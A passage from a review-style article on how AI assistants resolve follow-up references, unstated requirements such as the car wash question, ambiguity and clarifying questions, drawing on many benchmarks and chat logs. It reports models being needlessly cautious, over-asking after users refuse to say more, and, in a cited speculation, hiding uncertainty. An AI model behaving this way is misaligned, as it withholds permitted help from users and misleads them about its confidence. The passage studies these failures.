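| Pronoun | "Can you make it spicier?" | The dish |
| Ordinal | "Swap the second one" | The right list, and the order the user has in mind |
| Omitted words (*ellipsis*) | "And for ten?" | The question the user isn't repeating |
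| Description | "I'd like the cheaper version" | The options and their current prices |
| Earlier draft | "Go back to the menu we had before the salmon" | The right version of the menu |

Suppose the assistant offers two desserts for eight people, a lemon tart for 35 euros and a chocolate cake for 30. The user raises the number of guests to ten, and the assistant then suggests two wines. The user replies, "I'll take the cheaper one, if I can make it the day before." The assistant could work out what this means in four steps:

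1. **Find the candidates.** The user could mean either dessert or either wine.
2. **Apply recency.** The wines came up last, so they are the first guess.
3. **Apply meaning.** Nobody makes wine the day before a dinner, so the user means a dessert. The cake was the cheaper one.
4. **Check later edits.** The tart serves ten but the cake serves eight. Ten guests would need two cakes, for 60 euros, so the tart is now cheaper.

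A model that stops after the second step picks a wine, and one that stops after the third picks the cake. Even the fourth step isn't conclusive, because the user may still be thinking of the 30-euro price. A good reply would name the tart and explain why it is now cheaper.

### Pronouns in models and people

In their 2025 survey, Li and colleagues write that language models routinely misinterpret phrases such as "That one looks good". Newer models can do much better, at least with pronouns. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) had 73 people and more than 40 configurations of language models decide whether a form of "they" in Reddit comments referred to a group, to anyone of a certain kind (as in "any expert and their work") or to one particular person.

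The best model, Kimi K3 with web search, was right 94.5% of the time. A majority vote among 48 of the participants, who were linguistics students or said they had expertise in English, was right 86.2% of the time. One student scored 95.7%, higher than every model, but each participant saw only 48 of the 174 comments, so the student made about two mistakes. Some participants misapplied the categories, for example by treating "everyone" as generic when it counted as plural under the instructions. Accepting those answers raised the average of the better participants only from 78.5% to 79.7%.

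This test requires less than a conversation does, because a model can recognise that "them" means one person without knowing which person. Some of the Reddit comments made sense only with the rest of the thread. In one, the writer complained about someone who posted on social media but ignored a personal email, and only an earlier comment showed that this person was an artist. GPT-5 did worse on comments like these when it could open the thread than when it couldn't. When told to be cautious about opening threads, it opened 14 of the 34 it needed. Without that instruction, it opened 28 of the 34, but also 78 it didn't need.

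*Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether references that are difficult for people are also difficult for models. The references are descriptions rather than pronouns. In one story, a mechanic kicks a metal chair and, many sentences later, feels foolish for having kicked "the metal furniture". People read such a phrase more slowly when the chair was mentioned further back, or when the story also mentions another typical piece of furniture, such as a desk.

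The researchers measured how improbable the phrase was under each model, as a stand-in for reading time. Four of the five models showed the human pattern when the researchers varied the distance and whether the story's title drew attention to the object. None showed it when the researchers varied how typical the object and its competitor were. This is weak evidence about today's assistants because the models ranged from the very old GPT-2-XL to Mistral-24B, and there were too few stories for statistical tests.

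Competing mentions can still cause models to make errors. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), all ten open models resolved pronouns less accurately when the text contained one distractor. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 48.8%, while Qwen2.5-72B's fell less, from 93.2% to 82.0%.

Omitted words seem harder for models to handle than pronouns, perhaps because the text contains no word to interpret. In *C3* (2025), a test of assistants that listen and speak, most models did worse at filling in omitted words than at resolving pronouns and similar references. They also detected omissions more often than they could supply the missing words.

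### Six failures from a deployed chatbot

In a long conversation, a user may refer to something from many messages ago after mentioning something similar more recently. Researchers at Tencent and Peking University built *Hy-MultiTurn* partly to test such references. They reviewed failed conversations from a large Chinese chatbot, identified six recurring kinds of failure, and wrote new conversations in Chinese to test each kind. The 209 tasks each contain 12 to 76 user messages, many of them small talk. The researchers fixed the correct answers before adding the small talk, then checked that the additions didn't change those answers.

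They ran 22 model configurations three times each, testing some models both with and without reasoning. The main score is the share of criteria an answer meets, weighted by importance. In three of the six groups (remarks made in passing, holding back, and references), an answer that gets the central point wrong scores zero.

| What the assistant must do | Example | Best score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
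| Remember a remark made in passing | The user mentions cat hair, then much later asks for flowers, and lilies are toxic to cats | 71.2% | 44.6% |
| Follow dozens of accumulated rules | A recipe gains an ingredient, but its table must still have ten rows | 87.4% | 72.8% |
| Combine the latest values | A monthly price goes from 99 to 79 to 129 and back to 99, which also changes the annual price | 90.0% | 66.1% |
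| Find objects by several attributes | The user wants care notes for some of ten plants, chosen by type, place and symptoms | 95.2% | 75.9% |
| Hold back until a condition is met | A manager wants a quarantine plan for medicines, but nothing has formally triggered one | 64.8% | 56.5% |
| Resolve a distant reference | "Does it still go that way?" refers to a rule about refunds from a dozen messages earlier | 78.0% | 49.5% |

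GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score of the 22 models, 77.2%, but only 41.1% of its answers met every criterion, which was also the highest share. Grok 4.5 was close behind on both measures, and the difference in their overall scores was not statistically significant.

Grok 4.5 scored 78.0% on the reference tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.6%, GPT-5.5 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 67.9%. The group has only 35 tasks, so the nine-point gap between Grok and GPT-5.5 amounts to about three tasks.

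One of these tasks is about handing over equipment. In the ninth message, the user adds a missing vacuum pump to the handover list. Later, the user adds an old fixture to a separate log, then asks whether a scanner and a box of spare parts need temporary labels. The final message is "Does the unit that was added later need it too?"

The intended answer is presumably that the pump needs a cross-check of its records. The user says in the first message that "needs it" refers to this check when equipment is awaiting formal acceptance. But the two previous questions were about labels, so many people would probably think this one was too. A human score on the same tasks would help show how often the intended reading is the natural one.

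Models did better at finding objects by several attributes. In the plant task, the user asks for notes on three overlapping groups: small foliage plants away from the front desk, bamboo or ficus plants away from the pantry, and any plant that has yellowing tips or is sensitive to ventilation. A model has to retrieve what the user said earlier about each plant and apply every condition.

Grok 4.5 scored 95.2% on these object tasks partly because they are scored more leniently than the reference tasks. A model that chooses one wrong plant loses only some of the marks, whereas a model that chooses the wrong referent in a reference task loses all of them. Each object task has at least 24 criteria, so a model with this score could still get few answers entirely right.

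Reasoning also helped more with objects than with references. In the five models run both with and without it, reasoning raised object scores by 18 to 24 points, but reference scores by only 4 to 13. One likely explanation is that a model can work through a list of conditions one by one, but if it has picked the wrong referent, more reasoning still leads to a wrong answer.

### How selection lowers the scores

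The researchers ran a panel of models on 1,340 candidate tasks and kept those that were hard, that separated strong models from weak ones and that they could score cleanly. This selection makes the test more useful for comparing models, but it also makes the scores understate how well models do on typical requests.

The effect could be especially large for references, where the researchers kept 35 of 700 candidates (5%), compared with 35 of 85 for finding objects. A model could resolve 95% of the reference candidates correctly and still fail every reference task in the final test. The gap between the average scores, 49.5% for references and 75.9% for objects, therefore doesn't show that references are harder in ordinary use.

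The researchers also audited a separate sample of the chatbot's conversations to see whether the six kinds of failure matter in practice. With help from a language model, they labelled 1,875 conversations by their most serious problem. They found a substantial problem in 1,354 (72.2%), and 643 of those (47.5%) matched one of the six kinds. Failure to follow accumulated rules was the most common of the six, followed by failure to resolve a reference. Most of the other problems were errors such as invented facts, failed tools and missing answers.

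The sample came from a pool that the researchers had already filtered for likely problems, so the 72.2% does not measure the chatbot's failure rate. The audit is better evidence that reference errors are among the common multi-turn failures. It may still undercount them, because when a conversation had both a reference error and a more serious problem, the researchers counted only the more serious one.

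### Follow-ups that need tools

*ToolTurns* tests follow-ups in live conversations, where a simulated user responds to what the agent has just written. The nine models' average success rate was 67.9% on opening requests, 59.7% on first follow-ups and 59.0% on second follow-ups. Claude Opus 4.8, the most successful model, completed all three requests in only 39.8% of conversations.

Nearly all of the drop comes at the first follow-up, and two models, including Opus, improved at the second. If the growing conversation history were the main cause, scores should have kept falling.

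The researchers warn against taking the drop as the effect of depending on earlier turns, mainly because the LLM judge can't see earlier tool results. In one case, a tool listed 2.5 ether and 3,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, in the user's cryptocurrency wallet. The user then asked for a breakdown, and a second tool returned an empty list. Gemma 4 repeated the earlier figures, and the judge wrongly labeled them as made up. Gemma's answer may still have been wrong, because it didn't mention that the two tools disagreed. Nobody has measured how much of the drop comes from the judge not seeing earlier tool results.

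Some of the drop also comes from agents not following the test's protocol. GPT-OSS-120B lost 16.2 points between the opening request and the second follow-up, the most of any model. In 56.1% of its conversations, it wrote at least one answer as plain text instead of calling the function that marks a request as finished. The simulated user then kept talking, and the judge could score a later answer to a different question.

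The follow-ups may also be harder than the opening requests. GPT-4o-mini wrote the opening requests in advance, while Qwen3-32B wrote the follow-ups during the conversation, with instructions to explore something new. A fairer comparison would also test the agent on each follow-up in a new conversation, with the request rewritten to make sense on its own.

Still, some of the loss is probably real. GPT-OSS-120B invented dates for three basketball games, and the simulated user accepted them and asked when one of the games started. The agent identified which game the user meant, but the date it had given was false.

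### Rewriting a follow-up

An assistant can rewrite a follow-up as a self-contained request before acting on it. "And for ten?" might become "What would the salmon menu cost for ten people, with no nuts?" This is especially useful when the request goes to a search engine or another program that can't see the conversation. If the assistant shows the rewritten version, the user can also check it for misunderstandings.

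Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, measured how much search worsens without the earlier turns. They turned 750 questions into sharded conversations, in which later clues used phrases such as "that film". At each turn, the system searched a collection of documents and a language model answered from the results. Compared with asking the complete question at once, answer quality fell by 16.3% when the system searched with only the latest message and by 11.7% when it searched with all the user's messages joined together.

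Joining the messages is a crude form of rewriting, and it didn't always help. With BM25, a standard keyword search, answers were worse when the query contained every message. BM25 is very sensitive to wording. It found 45.6% of the relevant passages with the original question, but only 18.6% when the question was reworded as clues, all given in one message. The rewording hurt answer quality much less with three methods that first have a language model pick out names or keywords. With those methods, repeating the earlier clues could also bring performance back to the level of a complete question.

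A better query fixes only the search, though. Handa and Azad compared answers to complete questions with answers given in conversation, using only cases where the system had found every relevant passage in both settings. The answers in conversation still scored 11.6 points lower out of 100, so the models had trouble combining evidence that arrived over several turns.

Rewriting can also make a search worse. In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026), a language model rewrote 648 finance questions, which made the search results worse for 34.7% of them and better for 18.8%. One question was about "transferring" stock into an American retirement account. The rewrite changed this to "rollover", but the relevant document used only "transfer". Another rewrite added "in e-commerce platforms" to a question about personal finance. These questions already made sense on their own, so rewriting could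 help them less than it would help a follow-up like "And for ten?"

A rewrite that is too short can lose constraints. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) describes maths problems that a model solved correctly until a rewrite removed or obscured a necessary quantity or condition. Rewrites did less harm when the prompt told the model to preserve the phrasing and not shorten the problem. In the dinner example, rewriting "And for ten?" as "Plan a meal for ten" omits the nut allergy.

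Rewriting a user's message can also hide uncertainty, as with the mediator that Liu and colleagues propose. It is probably safer to add the missing details to the user's own words and pass on the original message as well.

### Going back to an earlier draft

Restoring an earlier version is harder than handling most references, because the assistant has to reproduce the old text as well as identify it. *MultiChallenge* (2025) includes conversations in which the user revises a schedule several times, then asks for "the plan we had before we adjusted the workshop's ending time". The model has to identify that version, copy it without inventing anything and make the next change to it.

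Edits can also change what a reference means. *LEDGER* (2026), which is about editing long documents, includes a test sequence that begins with "Move Section 4 earlier" and continues with "Merge it with Section 2". If Section 4 moves into second place, the old Section 2 becomes Section 3, and the user may be using either the old or the new numbering. The sequence ends with a request to add content to "the merged section", which didn't exist when the conversation began.

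If the assistant rewrites the whole document at each turn, small errors can build up. *FineEdit*, the system in *Bridging the Editing Gap in LLMs* (2025), made a series of edits, each to the output of the previous one. For Wikipedia text, the similarity to the correct text, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.85 for single edits and 0.70 for a series. For code, the similarity was nearly the same in both cases. This measure doesn't show whether a low score comes from a misunderstood reference or a badly made edit, and the models are old.

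One remedy is to keep a record of the edits outside the model. *VideoBanana* (2026) does this for video, in sessions of five to eight turns where the user revises, undoes and redoes earlier changes. With the same editor, accuracy on the final turn rose from 50.6 when each turn was handled separately to 85.3 when the system tracked the state set by all the turns so far. Text assistants could save every draft and restore the exact words, instead of having the model write them again from the conversation.

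Software can also make the location of an edit explicit. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), which finds research agents unreliable at revising reports over several turns, includes a prompt that gives the agent a list of edits. Each entry names the section and quotes a few words from the place to change, and the agent must leave everything else alone. But the user's feedback still has to be converted into that list. If "the second paragraph" is matched to a quotation from the wrong paragraph, the agent will edit the wrong paragraph.

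## Tests of unstated requirements and ambiguous requests

An unstated requirement appears nowhere in the conversation, so the assistant has to supply it from general knowledge. In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four assistants that they wanted to wash their car, and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, notes that a discussion of the user's post on the technology forum Hacker News drew 943 comments.

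Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 42 of the 53 models wrongly answered "walk" on the first try, and only five were consistently right when Opper repeated the question.

### How distance and purpose combine

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues measured how strongly seven open-weight models leaned towards each answer:

Score = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means that a model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the models had positive scores for all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2, meaning "walk" was nine times as probable as "drive", to 13.8, meaning it was about a million times as probable. Only GPT-OSS-120B gave "drive" the higher probability, and it did so for every wording.

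The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a coffee shop. Walking to a coffee shop makes sense if it is close, so the coffee shop score should fall as the distance grows. Driving is right for the car wash at any distance, so the car wash score should stay below zero and hardly change if the purpose of the trip determines the answer.

In all seven models, the car wash score fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee shop score. The purpose of the trip lowered the score by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. At short distances this reduction didn't outweigh the preference for walking, and the six models that failed switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

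GPT-OSS-120B followed the same pattern. Its preference for walking was weak (a score of 0.9) even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away, and the purpose of washing the car lowered its scores by 2.5 on average. Its answer was therefore "drive" at every distance, but mainly because its scores started low.

The models in this test had to answer without first writing out any reasoning, so the results may not hold for an assistant that reasons before it replies.

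### Testing with pairs of questions

A model may recommend driving because it inferred that the car must be at the car wash, or because it tends to recommend driving anyway. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues changed one fact so that the requirement no longer applied. For example, if the user is going there to buy a gift card, walking is fine.

They wrote 100 such pairs, called CORE-100, and kept only those where people agreed that the change reversed the right choice. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp, which is light enough to carry. Ten models chose between two actions in each version. The table shows how often the models chose the cautious action, which meets the requirement. The last column is the difference in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

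| | Cautious when the requirement applied | Cautious when it didn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 87 |

Every model was needlessly cautious more often than it missed a real requirement. A test with only the first version of each question can't detect this and would rank Claude Opus 4.6 first instead of fourth. The human figures make people look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the pairs.

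The two errors aren't always equally serious. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, but walking to the car wash means the car can't be washed. The difference in the table weights both errors equally, so a model with a lower score could still be more useful in some situations.

Models had the most trouble when something, such as the car, had to be present at the destination. They chose correctly 73% of the time in these cases and 92 to 100% of the time with other kinds of requirement, such as the shop offering the service. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on the car, models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

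The original question is now a poor test because its answer is widely available online. When Opper later tested a larger set of models, one model's answer recommended driving partly because "top models like Opus 4.6 and GPT-5" passed the test. A model could also have learned the answer in training. Paired questions give some protection, since a model that has memorised "drive" will get the gift card version wrong. CORE-100 tested models as they were in July 2026 and includes none released that autumn, so newer assistants may do better.

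### Prompts that fix one question

Jo tested which instructions would make Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer the car wash question correctly. One was a job interview template called STAR, in which the speaker describes the situation, task, action and result, in that order. The table shows the results of 20 attempts with each prompt.

| Instructions | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0% |
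| Adviser, with facts about the user's car and where it is parked | 30% |
| Adviser, with the STAR template | 85% |
| Adviser, with the template and the facts | 95% |
| All of these, with further background | 100% |

The template gave the model no new information but required it to state the task before answering. In all 17 successes with the template alone, the model described the task mainly as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it described the task as getting the person there.

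The template was much less effective inside a longer prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tested it with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a ten-line prompt, the model was right in all 20 attempts and in all 100 attempts of a repeat test. When the same template was part of a real interview-coaching app's prompt of more than 60 lines, the model was never right with one user profile and was right 30% of the time with another.

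Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion first. One reply began "Short answer: Walk." and then worked through the template, correctly noting that the car had to be there. A language model writes its answer from start to finish, so reasoning that comes after the conclusion can't change it.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate it. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and added many other rules, and no condition removed only the instructions to answer first. The follow-up didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without the template either, so the newer model may account for some of its 100% result. Extended reasoning was off throughout, and a model that reasons before its visible reply might avoid the problem.

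Both experiments also used a single question, so the template could simply have made the model favour driving. Li and colleagues tested three general prompts on their pairs, each with four models. One prompt asked for step-by-step thinking, one for a list of necessary conditions, and one for the steps or resources that the goal requires. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model reliably helped, improving DeepSeek R1's score by 4 points. Listing the necessary conditions barely changed how often GPT-5.4 met real requirements, but raised its rate of needless caution by 5 points.

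A fourth prompt told the model to imagine that the most important resource or place was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 was needlessly cautious 31 percentage points more often.

The same problem can affect LLM judges. When the researchers told a judge which requirement a pair of questions was testing, it rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to versions where the requirement no longer applied. When it saw only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no errors in 480 verdicts.

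### Noticing a problem and carrying on

Some requests are impossible because of an unstated requirement. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 of these for *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, including some that involve carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling up an electric car at a petrol station. Each includes prices, distances or other numbers that invite a calculation. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't supply a plan that ignores it.

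Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, passing 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 came second with 45.5%. Eight models passed less than 30% of the time. Pass rates were lower for requests with more numbers. But the researchers revised and selected the requests until a strong model failed them, so these scores don't indicate how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

Models often noticed the problem and helped anyway. GLM-5.1 did this with 44.0% of the requests and Claude Opus 4.7 with 13.5%. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognising the problem, but they leave out the answers in which it recognised the problem and refused. Including those answers lowers the figure to about 56% for GLM-5.1, and from 53.1% to about 17% for Claude Opus 4.7.

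The models usually had the knowledge they needed. The researchers took cases where four models had noticed the problem but complied, and asked them about the underlying fact without the task. All four answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

Adding a prompt to check whether the task was feasible raised pass rates substantially. Every request in this test is impossible, so looking for problems everywhere can only raise a model's score, which could explain why the result seems to contradict the CORE-100 results. The test would also need similar requests that are possible to show that the prompt improves judgement.

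### Recognising ambiguity without asking

A model can answer the car wash question from general knowledge, but it may not be able to tell from general knowledge what an ambiguous request means. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

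When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when given only the question, they nearly always answered it. The Claude models were the most likely to ask what the user meant, but did so for at most about 5% of ambiguous questions. Adding relevant passages from Wikipedia made the answers more accurate and clarifying questions even rarer.

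The gap is probably smaller than it appears from these numbers. Most models labeled many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent recognition came from a general tendency to use that label. The models were also told to answer directly, which discourages asking for clarification. And they are old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest tested.

Still, the pattern resembles what He and colleagues found with contradictory constraints. GPT-4o could usually detect the contradictions when asked about them but almost never mentioned them otherwise. Su and Cardie suggest, though they didn't test it, that training teaches models to hide uncertainty by rewarding answers that look helpful.

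### When to stop asking

One clarifying question may not be enough, because people sometimes give vague or contradictory replies. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 6,120 short conversations. Each starts with an ambiguous request and a clarifying question. A simulated user then replies in one of six ways: precisely, vaguely, off topic, inconsistently, with a factual error, or by refusing to say more. The model is supposed to answer after a precise reply or a refusal, and to ask again after any other reply.

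The table shows how often four of the ten models made the right choice after different replies.

| Model | Precise | Vague | Contradictory | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 94.8% | 91.9% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 40.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96.6% | 36.5% | 42.4% | 72.9% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too soon. That fits the small Qwen model, but Claude and Gemini mostly made the opposite mistake and kept asking. Another question can be reasonable after a precise reply, since the request may lack more than one detail, but it is harder to defend after the user has refused to say more.

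The researchers also report that performance drops sharply as a conversation goes on. Averaged over the ten models, their published scores fall from 76.6% at the first turn to 54.0% at the second and 49.2% at the third. But the later scores appear to be cumulative, counting a model as right only if it was also right at every earlier turn. If so, the second-turn score should be close to the product of the model's accuracy at each of the two turns, and it is:

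| Model | First turn | Second turn alone | Product | Published second-turn score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.7% | 72.1% | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.1% | 74.8% | 56.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 87.4% | 57.9% | 50.6% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4% | 71.2% | 38.0% | 38.0% |

The other six models match just as closely. Average accuracy at the second turn alone was 70.5%, so the real drop from the first turn was about 6 points instead of 23. Llama-3.1-8B improved between the two turns.

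The researchers' own system, ClarifyAgent, lists the missing details and predicts which of the six kinds of user it is talking to before deciding whether to ask. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 71.2% to 88.4%. The gain would probably be smaller with real people, because the test generates its replies using the same six kinds of user.

### Detecting missing information inside the model

Software could also look for signs inside the model that information is missing. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes to do this with six open-weight models. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random unanswerable question as more likely to be unanswerable than a random answerable one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

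Probes trained on one set of maths problems with missing quantities scored 0.77 to 0.97 on another set. Probes trained on passages that lacked the answer scored 0.77 to 0.90 on other passages. Transfer between maths and passages was much less dependable, ranging from worse than guessing to nearly perfect depending on the model and on which layer of the network the probe used.

The probes also transferred poorly from single questions to conversations. The researchers built 423 sharded conversations and labelled the point where the user had supplied enough information. In 74 to 98% of them, the probes trained on single questions marked this point too early, typically by one or two turns.

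Probes trained on the conversations scored about 0.93. But a simple program based only on which words the user had written scored 0.91, so the probes may not have detected much beyond the wording.

The researchers then used these probes to decide when a model should ask a question. A simulated user answered each question with a detail it hadn't yet revealed. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over four models.

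| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Respond as usual | 67.0% |
| Ask as often as the probe, but at random times | 48.3% |
| Ask when the probe detects missing information | 70.3% |
| Ask exactly when necessary information is missing | 73.1% |
| Restate all the user's messages before the final answer | 78.7% |
| Ask until the user has nothing left to add | 80.2% |

Questions at random times did a lot of harm, even though this simulated user never lost patience. Badly timed questions therefore do harm beyond annoying people.

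Perfect timing scored only 3 points higher than the probe, so detecting missing information wasn't the main obstacle. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that models make poor use of the replies. Restating the user's messages worked better and needed no probe. Asking until the user had nothing left to add worked best, but it relied on a count of the remaining details, information a real assistant doesn't have.

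Disagreement between models may also show that a request is ambiguous. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) collects several models' answers to the same request, groups them by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. The entropy is zero if all the models give the same answer. If they split evenly between a dinner for 200 euros and one for 250, the entropy is high and the request probably needs clarifying. The method uses these comparisons to create training examples, so the finished assistant doesn't have to consult other models.

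Agreement doesn't prove that the models have understood, though. The four assistants in the Mastodon post all said "walk", so the entropy of their answers would have been zero. Yang and colleagues partly address this by having another model judge whether the request itself is missing anything important.

### Guess, ask or answer several ways

An assistant can also answer an ambiguous request under several readings. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, give the example of a user who asks a database for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million. The budget could apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. Their model writes a labeled query for each reading, so the user can pick the right one without another exchange.

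They trained Qwen3 4B, a small model, with two rewards:

- For an ambiguous request, the reward is the share of the valid answers that the model found.
- For a clear request, it is the share of the model's answers that were valid.

The first reward encourages the model to cover every reading, and the second discourages it from inventing readings. The model found all the valid answers for 3.8% of ambiguous database requests before training and 74.1% afterwards. On a collection of databases it hadn't trained on, it did so for 49.1% of requests. For ambiguous questions about a passage of text, its success rate rose from 45.5% to 61.0%.

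However, the model also finds ambiguity where there is none. On clear questions about passages, it included the right answer 90.9% of the time, but only 40.7% of its answers were valid, so it must have given about two answers to a typical question. It did better on clear database requests, where 74.7% of its answers were valid.

Saparina and Lapata also compared their model with ACT, a system trained to ask clarifying questions. Their model's final answers were closer to the correct ones, scoring 83.0 compared with 75.1 for ACT. But ACT was built on an older model, so this is weak evidence that listing readings works better than asking.

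Listing every interpretation also becomes impractical when a request is unclear in several ways. The dinner request does not specify whether the user is cooking or ordering in, whether the budget covers the wine, or, after the change to ten guests, whether the total stays at 200 euros. With two possibilities for each, a complete answer would need eight plans. The assistant could instead write one plan and state its assumptions in one extra sentence, so the user can correct any wrong ones in the next message.

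Assistants have good reasons not to ask about everything. A question delays the answer, and Yang and colleagues point out that needless ones interrupt the conversation. Some users don't know what they want until they see a draft, and others refuse to say more, as one of the simulated users in ClarifyMT-Bench does. The theory of asking also suggests that an assistant should ask only when the user's reply could change what it does.

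Developers take a similar view in the guidelines they publish for their models. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should weigh the problems a wrong assumption could cause against the burden of asking. For simple tasks in a live conversation, they can usually make a reasonable guess and state their main assumptions. For complex tasks, where a wrong guess could cause significant problems, they should usually ask first.

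Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, puts more emphasis on interpretation. It tells Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider the user's deeper goals and unstated standards. For example, someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. But Claude shouldn't assume too much about what the user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

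Under either document, an assistant planning the dinner could reasonably draft a menu for 200 euros and mention that it took this as the total for all ten guests, but it should ask whether that is correct before placing a non-refundable catering order.

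## Logs of real conversations

Logs show how people phrase requests and what they change after seeing an answer, but they don't show what people wanted and rarely show why they left. Suppose the assistant sends the menu for ten, mentions that it took 200 euros as the total, and the user never replies. The user may have accepted the menu, given up, or asked another assistant, and the log would look the same in each case.

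Most public studies use WildChat, whose creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. The first version has about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. A larger version runs to mid-2025, but its newest model is GPT-4.1-mini, so the failure rates below describe outdated assistants. Some researchers use such logs to train user simulators.

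WildChat isn't representative of ordinary use. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) found that 16% of a random sample of 26,958 English WildChat conversations used one viral template for writing image prompts. Another 6% seem to come from a bot in a chat group for the game Blockman Go. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Even among users active on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of conversations in WildChat, compared with 3.5% in Copilot.

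### What people write after the first answer

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the user messages in the first version of WildChat. The first message in each conversation counts as the first request, and GPT-4o put every later message into one of four groups. The last column leaves out first requests.

| Type of message | What it includes | Share of all messages | Share of later messages |
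|---|---|---|---|
| First request | The opening message | 27.07% | |
| New request | A new topic, a substantially reworded request or unrelated text | 40.40% | 55% |
| Renewed attempt with feedback | A refinement, a clarification or a comment on the answer | 26.51% | 36% |
| Renewed attempt without feedback | The same request again | 4.77% | 7% |
| Positive feedback | Praise or thanks | 1.25% | 2% |

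Roughly a third of later messages refine an earlier request. The true share is probably higher, because someone who rewrites a whole dinner request to add an allergy may be counted as making a new request. The label for refinements also covers both corrections of the assistant ("I said no nuts") and new ideas from the user ("actually, make it ten people"), so we can't use it to tell how often each occurs.

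These shares seem to leave out conversations with only one user message. If 27.07% of messages are first requests, the average conversation has 3.7 user messages, but Jin and colleagues report an average of 2.54 turns for WildChat.

Messages in which users retry a request with feedback average 272 characters, compared with 725 for first requests. Users mostly write only the correction and leave the assistant to find the rest of the request in earlier turns. After the fifth turn, these retries make up 83.15% of user messages. People who already have what they need tend to leave sooner, so this figure doesn't mean that a typical conversation turns into a series of corrections. Users praise answers so rarely that their silence is weak evidence of whether they liked one.

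The more recent AI Fluency Index (Anthropic, 2026) covers 9,830 Claude conversations with several exchanges from one week in January 2026. Users refined their work in 85.7% of them. This figure counts conversations with at least one refinement, so it is not directly comparable with the much lower WildChat figure. If each later message had an independent 36% chance of being a refinement, 83% of conversations with four later messages would contain at least one. The two figures could therefore describe similar behaviour.

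About an eighth of the Claude conversations produced an output such as a document, program or app. In these, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format than in other conversations, but 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. Anthropic suggests that polished results may discourage checking, but that users may also check them outside the conversation, by testing a program or showing a draft to a colleague.

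Refinement may help with long tasks. In an earlier Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, Claude succeeded on about 60% of tasks under an hour and 45% of those over five hours when developers' software sent the requests. Success fell to 50% for tasks of around 3.5 hours. Anthropic estimated that in the chat app it would fall to 50% only for tasks of about 19 hours, and it attributes the difference to users correcting the assistant along the way. But people also choose which tasks to bring to a chat, and they may split a long one into easier steps, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of refinement alone.

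### Who asks the questions

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared WildChat and Bing Chat with MultiWOZ, the collection in which people play both the tourist and the clerk. GPT-4o-mini labelled what each message did. The table shows shares of the user's or the assistant's messages.

| | Model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
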